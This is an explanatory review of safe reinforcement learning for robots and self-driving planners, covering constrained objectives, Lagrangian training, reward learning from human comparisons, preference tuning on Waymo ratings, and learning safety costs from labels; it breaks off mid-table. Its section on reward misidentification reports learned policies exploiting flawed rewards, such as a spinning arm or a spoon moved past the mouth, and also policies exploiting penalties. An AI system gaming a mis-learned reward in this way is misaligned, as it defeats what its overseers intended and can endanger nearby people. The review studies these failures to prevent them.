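# Human feedback for keeping learned policies within safety constraints in vehicles and robots: methods and evidence on reliability

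## The feedback loop and what a safety constraint is

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, the result is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the score. Engineers use it for cars, drones, robot arms and walking robots. When these machines share space with people, behaviour that raises the task score can also hurt someone. Researchers therefore add limits on unsafe behaviour, and because much of what counts as unsafe is hard to define, they rely on human judgement. People provide it by comparing recordings, marking moments as dangerous, praising or scolding the machine, taking over the controls, or letting a camera track their eyes.

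### Policy, reward and trajectory

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a pavement. Once a second, its sensors measure its position, its speed and the people nearby, which together make up the state. The robot then takes an action, which consists of a speed and a heading. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, in practice usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. After each action the robot receives a reward, for example 10 points for handing over the parcel and minus 0.01 for every second of the trip. The full sequence of states and actions from depot to door is a trajectory, and a short contiguous piece of it is a segment. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, meaning the average over all the ways a delivery could go. Deliveries vary because of pedestrians, wet paving and the policy's own randomness.

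Formally, this arrangement is a Markov decision process. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lists the usual components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) points out that people complicate this model because they adapt to the robot while it adapts to them, so the probabilities shift during training.

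Safety enters through a second number, the cost. Let the robot incur a cost of 1 for every second it spends within half a metre of a pedestrian, and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the threshold, the most cost a policy may incur. The constrained Markov decision process then asks for the policy that will

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

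With d = 2, the robot should deliver as fast as it can while spending, on average, no more than two seconds per delivery too close to a person. The constraint lets the designer state this limit directly in seconds. If the designer instead subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each second spent too close, they would have to guess how many points to subtract.

### How training enforces the limit

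Standard training algorithms push a single number upwards. Lagrangian training folds the constraint into that number by charging for cost at a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

The algorithm alternates between two moves. It changes the policy to raise L at the current price, and then it changes the price. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, writes out the standard rule for the second move:

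λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. The penalty weight rises when the cost exceeds d and falls when the cost is below d. It never drops below zero, because a negative weight would reward the robot for crowding people.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut past a busy bus stop. The shortcut saves four minutes, worth 2.4 points, but puts the robot too close to someone for five seconds, when the limit is two. The longer route involves no such seconds. Set η to 0.1, start λ at 0, and assume that the algorithm finds the best policy for each value of λ. At λ = 0 the policy takes the shortcut, which is 3 seconds over the limit, so λ rises to 0.3. The penalty for the shortcut is now 1.5 points, still less than the 2.4 points gained, so the policy takes it again and λ rises to 0.6. The penalty is then 3 points, and the policy takes the longer route. This is 2 seconds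 under the limit, so λ falls to 0.4 and the policy returns to the shortcut. λ then moves to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and so on without settling. The policy takes the shortcut in two of every five rounds, so the average over the rounds is exactly 2 seconds, but in any single round the policy is either over the limit or more cautious than necessary. The best policy under this constraint takes the shortcut on a random 40% of deliveries.

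Real training changes the policy gradually, but oscillation is a familiar problem there too. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on safety violations) lagging behind the policy, so that it stays too low for too long and then overshoots. Its remedy adds a quadratic penalty that applies as soon as a violation occurs, and replaces the single multiplier with a network that sets one for each state, so that a school gate can have a higher multiplier than an empty street. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering to steady the multiplier, but was tested only in simulation. Both try to fix a weakness that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez had already listed, along with the method's sensitivity to the multiplier's starting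 value and the step size. On a physical machine, a policy saved in the wrong round may therefore break the limit even though training looked fine on average.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The robot that takes the shortcut on 40% of its deliveries satisfies the constraint perfectly. It also spends five seconds too close to people on two trips in five. Whether to call it safe depends on which limit one has in mind, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogued seven. Three of them matter most here:

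- a limit on average cost, as above;
- a limit on the probability that a trajectory contains any violation at all;
- no violation at any step, with probability 1.

Four ways of driving the robot show how far apart these are. The first three have the same average cost.

| Behaviour over many deliveries | Average cost | Deliveries with a violation | Average cost at most 2? | Violation in at most 5% of deliveries? | No violation at any step? |
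|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds too close in 40% of deliveries | 2 | 40% | yes | no | no |
| Two seconds too close in every delivery | 2 | 100% | yes | no | no |
| Forty seconds too close in one delivery out of 20 | 2 | 5% | yes | yes | no |
| Always the long way, never too close | 0 | 0% | yes | yes | yes |

The behaviour in the third row passes the probability test, yet it may well be the one a pedestrian would fear most, because the test records only whether a violation happened, not how long it lasted. The average has limits too, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their expected-cost constraint is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d".

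Tightening the threshold of a constraint in the first sense can guarantee one in the second. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues take from work on planning under chance constraints. If the robot's expected number of unsafe seconds per delivery is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of its deliveries contain an unsafe second. With d = 2 the inequality gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same idea into the cost function. For a run of T + 1 steps and a permitted probability δ, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to an unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to a safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most 0. Without discounting, that total equals the expected number of unsafe steps minus δ, so meeting the requirement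 also meets the limit on probability. The requirement can be stricter than necessary, since the robot in the third row meets the 5% limit but has 40 times the expected number of unsafe steps that the requirement allows.

Averaging over time errs in the other direction, by hiding brief violations. The robot in the second row is too close for 2 seconds out of about 600, so it is safe about 99.7% of the time, yet every delivery contains a violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the general point that meeting a probability limit on average over time is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole run.

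Enforcing the third meaning reduces reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, although it looks like the most desirable of the three. A robot on a pavement may also be unable to satisfy it as written, because a pedestrian can walk up to the robot while it is standing still. The designer then has to redefine the cost so that it counts only what the robot could have avoided. One way to enforce a limit at every step is a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe.

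All three meanings leave open how to measure compliance with the limit and when the limit has to hold. Testers cannot observe an expected cost directly, so they estimate it by averaging over repeated runs. A test of 20 deliveries with the third robot would show no violation about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). As for when the limit has to hold, Vignola and colleagues observe that many algorithms for constrained problems ensure safety only once training has converged, and may break the limit before then. This does no harm in a simulator, but training on a street would involve real violations.

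### Why people come into it

The discussion so far assumes a cost function, but for most machines nobody has one. The half-metre rule allows the robot to block a wheelchair ramp or follow a child home at a distance of one metre. It also forbids the robot to stand in a queue. A designer can patch each case only after someone has thought of it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) argues for learning the distance from people rather than fixing it by rule, because the distance that people find comfortable changes with the robot's speed and the situation. *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* (Emami, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes a car on a road where pedestrians often cross outside the marked crossings. The car's model performs badly there, and an operator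 who knows the area overrides it and adjusts the reward in favour of the pedestrians.

The second reason is that learning by trial and error can cause damage. Nobody knows a machine's dynamics exactly, so any action during training might end in a crash. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez hold that an algorithm cannot rule out bad outcomes without some outside knowledge of its surroundings. A person who can see that the robot is about to roll off the kerb has that knowledge. The case is stronger when a robot learns in physical contact with someone, as in rehabilitation. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* treats the number of training samples as an ethical matter, because every sample is an interaction with a human body.

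These two reasons call for different people. A rater judges recorded behaviour, with time to think and replay it, and mainly helps with the missing cost function. A supervisor watches the machine live and can intervene, and so can also prevent damage during training. In many experiments, a script or a trained network simulates the rater or supervisor.

### The signals people give

| Signal | When the person gives it | What it tells the learner | What it costs the person |
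|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Afterwards, as a rater, with two recordings side by side | Which trajectory or segment is better, but not by how much or whether either is acceptable | Attention, for hundreds to thousands of pairs |
| Safety label | Usually afterwards, as a rater | Whether a state, segment or trajectory is safe | One decision per item, and a standard to keep constant across items |
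| Praise or blame, by voice or button | Live, as a supervisor, within moments of the action | That something just done was good or bad, but not what to do instead | Continuous watching and quick reactions |
| Takeover | Live, as a supervisor, when trouble seems near | That the policy's action was unacceptable, and what the person did in its place | Constant vigilance, fatigue, and the skill to operate the machine |
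| Gaze | While the person watches or operates the machine | Which parts of the scene matter, but not which action is right | Little deliberate effort, but an eye tracker and its calibration |

The ideas behind the table are older than the current systems. Eitan Altman's standard textbook on constrained Markov decision processes dates from 1999. Learning from comparisons usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one item is preferred. Ernst Zermelo had a version of it before Bradley and Terry did. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, already listed praise and blame, preferences and attention among five forms of guidance. They compared the person giving guidance to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without being able to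 perform the skill at the same level. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier classification of limits as soft, probabilistic or hard, which is close to the three meanings above. These surveys, and the two from 2024 on formulations and on safe and robust learning, are useful for definitions and the history of the ideas but out of date on what systems can do.

When people give feedback unprompted, their silence also carries information, but its meaning is unclear. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes supervisors as taking over only when the machine reaches a problematic or unfamiliar state, so a stretch without a takeover may mean that the supervisor approved or that they missed something. Prompting people at fixed intervals would remove this ambiguity, and Coroiu and colleagues tested how it affects the answers. In their study, 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop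 beside a simulated humanoid robot and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down on whether the robot kept sufficient distance. The system prompted 21 of them after every third crate that the robot carried to the conveyor belt, and the other 23 opened the question whenever they liked.

Prompting produced more answers, about 9 per person compared with 5, with no credible difference in mental load. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones, and the unprompted answers matched much more closely how safe people later said, in a questionnaire, that they had felt. The prompts came at the end of a task, when people may feel generous, and the robot always stopped at one metre, so "sufficient" was literally true. The participants were staff of the research institute. No policy learned from their answers, so the result concerns the quality of the feedback, and whether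 it leads to a safer robot remains open.

Evidence of this kind is scarce. For the same paper, Coroiu and colleagues searched for studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people trained robots and the researchers measured effects on both the robot and the person. They kept 20 of 199 records. Most of these studies had fewer than 25 participants, and only one measured perceived safety.

The last column of the table is the hardest to compare across papers. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call live intervention a "human bottleneck" because the people who keep training safe also limit how long it can run. Researchers tend to report data needs as a single count. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* objects that this can make a method that needs 10,000 simulated episodes look less demanding than one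 that needs 100 human comparisons, or the reverse, regardless of who bears the effort. For a rehabilitation patient, the 100 comparisons are the greater burden, though the patient can judge which of two movements was better without being able to perform either.

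## Learning a reward from comparisons of recorded behaviour

A rater who compares two recordings gives one answer, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every one of perhaps a million steps. Researchers therefore train a second neural network, the reward network, on the rater's answers and use it to score each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works with large neural networks and with raters who know nothing about the algorithm. Earlier methods had relied on hand-designed features or on problems with only a few dimensions. In the same year, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied active preference learning, in which the algorithm chooses which comparisons it asks for, to driving.

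### The training loop

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the method into four phases that repeat: collecting trajectories, asking for preferences, inferring the reward and optimising the policy. For the delivery robot, the steps would be these:

1. The current policy, random at first, drives the robot, and a computer stores the trajectories.
2. An algorithm cuts short segments out of them and selects pairs.
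3. A rater watches both clips of a pair and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
4. The reward network, which turns a state and an action into a number, adjusts its weights so that the segments the rater preferred get higher totals.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise those numbers.
6. The new policy drives the robot again and produces new behaviour to compare.

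Christiano and colleagues asked raters to compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, which took three to five seconds per pair. They chose comparisons over absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task produced a policy that performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, meaning the simulator's built-in reward function. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as those of a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On a four-legged walking task, people did better than the simulated rater, apparently because the researchers had told them to prefer a robot that stood upright. The evidence from human raters is limited, however, because each result comes from a single training run and one of the researchers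 did the rating on two of the eight tasks.

### From answers to scores

The Bradley–Terry model links the reward network's numbers to the rater's answers. Write S(A) for the sum of the network's outputs over all steps of segment A. The probability that the rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(S(A)) / (exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))).

Suppose segment A has a score of 2 and segment B a score of 1. The formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, that the rater prefers A. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that answer. If the rater prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the weights shift further to bring the two scores together or reverse them. If the rater calls the pair equal, the loss is the average of the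 losses for the two answers, which is smallest when the scores match.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The reward network's output therefore has no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to average zero. This loses information that matters for safety. A rater who watches the robot hit one pedestrian hard and another gently will prefer the second clip, but the training loss does not capture that both were unacceptable.

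The formula also treats mistakes on obvious pairs as nearly impossible. With a score difference of 10, it gives the worse segment a probability of less than one in 20,000 of being chosen, so a single accidental answer produces a loss of 10 and a large correction in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. No answer can then have a probability below 5%, and the loss from an accidental answer stays near 3. The actual error rate has to be measured separately.

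The pairwise formula also assumes that preferences are transitive. If a rater prefers a fast pass to a slow one, a slow one to a stop, and a stop to a fast pass, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite psychological research against this assumption and drop the formula. Their method sorts segments into a preferred and a non-preferred set, learns a compact description of the preferred set, and rewards the policy for behaviour that resembles that set.

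### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The reward network learns very little from most pairs of clips. If one clip shows the robot driving smoothly and the other shows it lying on its side, the network soon predicts the rater's answer with near certainty, and asking wastes the rater's time. One could instead ask about the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, but such a prediction may mean either that the network has not yet learned to tell the clips apart or that the clips are equally good, in which case the rater's answer is random.

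Training several reward networks on different random samples of the answers helps to separate these cases. If three networks predict 90%, 50% and 10% for the same pair, the rater's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three predict 50%, the pair is probably a tie. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in their tests it did worse than random selection on some tasks. Disagreement shows where the networks need more training data, but this may be for behaviour that the finished policy will never produce.

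Using recordings that nobody rated has reduced the number of comparisons needed by much more. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) first trained part of the reward network to predict what happens next, using everything the robot had experienced, and then fitted it to comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a simulated walker averaged 66% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward. The same algorithm without the prediction task reached 21% with 50 comparisons and 74% with 500. On a simulated arm that had to press a button, however, the better of two versions brought no improvement at 10,000 comparisons, and the other version's performance collapsed. The comparisons in these tests came from a simulated rater that never made a mistake.

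### Training the policy on comparisons directly

The loop has two stages that can each go wrong, since the reward network may be inaccurate and reinforcement learning on its output may be unstable. Direct preference optimisation, a method carried over from language models, removes both by letting the policy serve as its own scorer. It suits policies that assign a probability to a whole trajectory, as many driving planners do. Training starts from a pretrained policy and keeps a frozen copy as a reference. The score of a trajectory is

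β · ln(π / π_ref),

where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the trajectory, π_ref is the probability under the frozen copy, and β sets how firmly the copy holds the policy back. These scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the cross-entropy loss then adjusts the policy itself.

The trained policy starts out identical to the reference, so both trajectories of a pair score 0 and the formula gives 50%. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the scores differ by ln 4, about 1.39, and the formula gives 80%. With β = 0.1, the same change gives only 53%, so the loss stays higher and training moves the policy further from the reference.

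Among related methods, Rajaram and colleagues list Contrastive Preference Learning, which turns policy training into supervised learning on preferred and rejected segments, and Inverse Preference Learning, which rewrites the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the long-run value of an action. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a variant that learns from single trajectories marked as desirable or undesirable instead of pairs.

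A weakness of direct training is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall even when both trajectories become less likely, provided the rejected one's score drops more. The lost probability then goes to trajectories that nobody has compared. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning* warns that preference training alone tends to become unstable and drift, and it adds a reward computed for every candidate trajectory to stabilise the policy.

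### Driving planners and robots tuned on human judgement

A driving planner usually proposes several trajectories for the next few seconds, and often more than one is feasible. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that a comparison can then determine which is most appropriate, even though traffic rules often can't. According to the survey, the methods differ mainly in how they build the pairs they compare. Some pairs come from takeovers, with the driver's action as the preferred one.

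The main public source of human ratings for this purpose comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, selected from situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, such as furniture on the road or a falling scooter. For one moment in a segment, expert raters score three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10. A planner's rater feedback score measures how closely its trajectory matches the ones raters scored highly. Waymo released these ratings for only the 479 validation segments, so outside teams have few to train on.

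*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used this dataset to compare human preferences with machine-made ones. Five of its six authors work at Waymo, and its planner was pretrained on Waymo's internal driving data. The planner takes four seconds of driving as input and predicts the next five. For the machine-made preferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that processes images and text, was given each scene's camera views and twelve trajectories from the planner, and picked the best trajectory. Pairing that trajectory with each of the others gave eleven pairs per scene, compared with three from the human ratings.

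| Training after pretraining | Source of the pairs | Rater feedback score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 7.29 |
| Direct preference training only | Gemini | 7.44 |
| Imitation of the trajectory that raters scored highest | none | 7.84 |
| Imitation plus direct preference training | Human raters | 8.01 |
| Imitation plus direct preference training | Gemini | 8.16 |

Imitating one good trajectory per scene accounts for most of the gain, and human comparisons add another 0.17 points. Gemini supplied almost four times as many pairs per scene as people did, so the last row is not good evidence that it judges driving better. The trajectories Gemini picked scored 7.30, hardly above the 7.23 of those to which the planner already gave the highest probability. Preference training without imitation (second row) raised the score but increased the average distance from the best human-rated trajectory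 from 3.1 to 3.8 metres, which is consistent with the weakness described above.

*Poutine* (2025) won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99 on the hidden test set. Its planner learned first from 94 hours of recorded driving, then from fewer than 500 human-rated frames. The second stage used reinforcement learning instead of direct preference training. Before that stage, the planner scored 8.12 on the validation set, close to the score of the human expert's own driving. The validation and test sets contain different scenes, so the difference between the two scores does not measure what the human ratings contributed.

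All of these scores come from recorded scenes. The planned trajectories were never driven, so other road users could not react to them, and a small error in one second could not put the car in a worse position for the next. A higher score means closer agreement with raters about five seconds of driving, but it does not measure how often the car would crash.

Much of the "human preference" data in this literature also comes partly or wholly from sources other than human comparisons. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a model to choose between two driving trajectories as a person would, but enlarges its training set with automatically assigned labels and choices made by GPT-5. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bases its reward on how closely the planned trajectory matches a recording in the desired style, not on comparisons. Both approaches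 may be useful, but neither paper shows how well a planner learns from human raters.

Tests with people and a physical robot are rarer still. In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a method for assistive robots, which feed or otherwise care for people, in simulations and a user study with eight participants. They kept the pretrained policy frozen because training all of it on a user's preferences can damage its original skill. Instead, they learned a reward from one user's comparisons and trained an additional network to adjust each action to increase that reward while staying close to the original action. They report better personalisation and less loss of skill than with earlier methods. A study of eight people can show that users notice a difference, but it is far too small to detect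 rare unsafe behaviour.

### When the reward network learns the wrong feature

A reward network can predict raters' answers almost perfectly, yet a policy trained on its output can still behave absurdly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers added varying amounts of randomness to a skilled policy to produce trajectories ranging from good to bad, and a simulated rater compared them by their true reward. They trained the reward network on 52,326 comparisons, tested it on 1,770 comparisons of other trajectories, and trained policies on its output.

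| Task | Reward network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of the policy trained on it | Success of a policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. On that approach, the distance between spoon and mouth and the signed difference between their positions shrink together, so either one fits the rater's answers. The network relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, high speed happened to be weakly correlated with high reward, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it.

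The reinforcement learning algorithm worked as intended in these cases, and the fault lay in the learned reward. In the reaching task, the spinning policy scored 45 on the learned reward and −43 on the true reward, while the competent policy scored 3.4 and −5.6. The spinning policy had left the region that the comparisons covered, and the network's outputs outside that region did not reflect the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and relates it to a video game in which the coin always lies at the right-hand end, so an agent learns to run right instead of collecting the coin.

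The delivery robot could fail in the same way. If it passed pedestrians on the left in every recording, a reward for moving further left would fit the raters' answers as well as a reward for staying further from the person. A policy that maximised the reward for moving left would drive into the road.

Tien and colleagues tried several remedies:

- More comparisons of the same kind helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% at 780 comparisons to 60% at 52,326, but reaching only went from 4% to 10%.
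- Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly with reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was one that the task needs.
- Penalising the policy for leaving the region of the comparisons made matters worse, because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty too.

Learning also suffers when the reward network can't observe something the rater judges by. In another version of the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the rater took the food into account but the reward network had no information about it. The arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Human raters will often respond to things that a robot's sensors miss, such as a pedestrian's startled face.

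The standard reply is that raters can correct this during training, because the policy produces new behaviour in step 6. If it starts to spin, raters see this and mark it down. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all comparisons at the start of training, from a simulated rater, and got clearly worse policies. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

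Fresh comparisons reduce the problem in some settings, but not reliably. Tien and colleagues also ran 50 rounds in which they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and retrained both the reward network and the policy. The network still predicted the comparison answers well, but the policies remained poor. They describe this test as preliminary. One possible reason the result differed from the 2017 experiments is that their reward network started out wrong and was still trained on many old comparisons, whereas the 2017 network learned alongside the policy from the beginning. How much fresh comparisons would help on a real machine is unknown.

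On a real machine, this fix also has a drawback, because the robot must perform the bad behaviour before a rater can reject it. That is harmless in a simulator. When a robot arm is holding a spoon near someone's face, either a simulator must replace the person or something other than the reward must stop the arm.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to maximise. A better check is to have people compare the trained policy with one already known to behave well. In all three tasks, the learned reward ranked those two policies in the wrong order.

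### How speed buys off danger

Even a reward network that has learned the right features can produce an unsafe policy, because it adds their contributions into one number. Suppose the network for the delivery robot in the previous section has correctly learned from raters' choices that each second of delay loses 0.01 points and each second too close to a pedestrian loses 0.3. The shortcut past the bus stop gains 2.4 points for the time saved and loses 1.5 for crowding pedestrians, so the policy takes it every time. A shortcut that saved ten minutes would gain 6 points, enough to offset up to 20 seconds of crowding.

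Lagrangian training would raise the penalty weight while the robot was over its safety limit, but the learned reward keeps the weight at 0.3 whatever the robot does.

Raters do not fully solve this problem by refusing the trade. Suppose they always prefer the long way round, and every shortcut in the recordings involves five seconds of crowding and saves at most four minutes. Any penalty above 0.48 points per second then ranks the long way first in every pair. If the network learns a penalty of 0.6, five seconds of crowding subtract 3 points, and a shortcut that saves ten minutes again scores higher than the long way. The raters had an absolute limit in mind, but the network could only learn from their answers that the penalty must be high enough for the cases they saw.

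Driving researchers have had the same difficulty scoring planners. Xu, Lin and colleagues criticise an established benchmark score for giving heavy weight to progress and comfort, when comfort should come second to safety in an emergency. They replaced it with human ratings, which can reflect what a rater considers most important in each scene, but a rating from 0 to 10 still combines everything into one number. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their training with a jaywalker who has almost finished crossing. The earlier versions of the planner hold back, while the preference-tuned version takes what they call a "more efficient and human-like trajectory". That may well be the better choice, but the score does not show how much distance from the pedestrian the planner gave up. A safety cost with its own threshold would keep safety separate from efficiency, and people can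 also help define that cost by comparing or labelling behaviour for safety alone.

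## Learning the safety limit itself from human labels

The delivery robot's reward is easy to write by hand, but its cost function is not. A self-driving car's cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, and account for every nearby vehicle at every step. Even once defined, such a function can be slow to compute. One family of methods therefore keeps the hand-written reward and learns only the cost function from human labels.

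Lagrangian training then enforces the threshold on the learned cost, so on average, saving time can no longer make up for extra violations. This depends on the learned cost being accurate. The robot gives up reward unnecessarily if the cost is too high, while a cost that is too low lets the policy satisfy a looser limit than people intended, without any sign of this in the training log.

### From labelled segments to single steps

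In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) proposed a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback. They assume that the designer knows the reward and the threshold, and that every step is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. Between rounds of training, a rater watches a complete trajectory, then labels each segment, marking it unsafe if it contains any unsafe moment. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected raters to be less consistent if they had to weigh the number of unsafe moments or follow their own judgement.

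These labels describe segments, but the policy needs a cost at every step. Write p₁ for the network's estimate of the probability that the first step is safe, p₂ for the second, and so on. Under the strict rule, the probability that a segment of k steps gets a safe label is then

P(safe) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ.

Adjusting the network until these products match the labels fails for long segments. If the network gives each of 500 steps a 99% chance of being safe, the product is about 0.007, so the network predicts an unsafe label almost with certainty even though it rates no single step as dangerous. If the rater does label the segment unsafe, the loss is only 0.007, and training does little to identify which steps were unsafe. A safe label would produce a loss of 5. In a test with labels for whole trajectories, Chirra and colleagues found that the gradients, which determine how training changes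 the network's weights, quickly vanished or exploded.

Their alternative, the surrogate loss, gives each step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. It is never smaller than the original loss, so reducing it also puts a ceiling on the original. Many of the labels for single steps are wrong, of course. If the robot crowds someone at a bus stop for 5 seconds of a ten-minute trip, the other 595 seconds count as unsafe too. But as long as the rater is accurate, the errors all go in one direction. An unsafe step always receives an unsafe label, while a safe step receives a mixture. The best possible classifier estimates the probability that a step is safe as

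p = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe),

where n_safe counts how often the step appeared in segments with a safe label and n_unsafe how often it appeared in the others. The learned cost is 1 wherever p is below one half.

Suppose a rater labels 100 deliveries as whole trips, and the robot crowds someone at the bus stop in 30 of them. Crowding appears only in trips labelled unsafe, so its p is 0 and its cost is 1. Leaving the depot appears in all 100 trips, 70 of them labelled safe, so its p is 0.7 and its cost is correctly 0. Early in training, though, the robot might commit a violation on 80 of 100 trips. The p for leaving the depot then falls to 0.2, and its learned cost becomes 1 even though the action is safe. Labelling the trips in 10-second segments would solve this, because the segments at the depot would all be labelled safe, but the rater would have to give 60 times as many labels.

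### What the safety guarantee rests on

Mistakes like the one at the depot make the robot too cautious but never reckless. Chirra and colleagues show this formally. For any policy, the expected learned cost equals the expected true cost plus the expected number of safe steps that the classifier marks as unsafe (later steps count for less if the problem uses discounting). That number can't be negative, so any policy whose learned cost is below the threshold also has a true cost below it.

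The result needs labels for every state. For a state that no rater has seen, the formula for p divides zero by zero. In practice, a neural network estimates p from states that look similar, but the proof does not cover that estimate. The method tries to limit these gaps by choosing which trajectories to show the rater. It sorts states into bins and selects every trajectory that contains at least a set number of states from empty bins. As the policy stabilizes, fewer trajectories qualify and requests for labels gradually stop. In one test, this worked better than choosing about the same number of trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. A robot on a real street will still meet unlabelled situations for as long as it operates.

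The proof also requires that no unsafe step ever appear in a segment labelled safe. The formula tolerates some labelling errors, since an unsafe step keeps its cost of 1 as long as more than half of its appearances are in segments labelled unsafe. A rater who misses one violation in ten at random would therefore have little effect on the learned costs. Consistently missing the same kind of violation is much worse. If raters don't notice when the robot blocks a wheelchair ramp, they will label most of those segments safe, the cost of blocking the ramp will be 0, and the policy can block it on every trip while satisfying the learned constraint.

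Training also corrects underestimates of the cost more readily than overestimates. The policy avoids situations where the learned cost is too high, so it never collects the labels that would correct the mistake. It does enter situations where the learned cost is too low, and the rater's new labels then raise it. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason why policies became too cautious when training used only the labels from roughly the last two rounds. This is convenient in a simulator because the dangerous errors get corrected, but on a physical machine the correction comes only after the policy has violated the safety limit.

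### How much labelling the tasks required

A simulated rater with access to the true cost supplied all the labels in these experiments. Chirra and colleagues compared their policies with the best run of a standard algorithm that was given the true cost. On 7 of 11 simulated robot tasks, the average policy trained on the learned cost came to within about 80% of that run's return. Five of the 11 illustrate the range:

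| Task | Steps covered by one label | Trajectories shown to the rater | Return with learned cost (true cost) | Safety with learned cost (true cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle: circle without crossing a boundary | 500 | 890 | 36.4 (45.3) | violations in 1.9% of steps (0.4%) |
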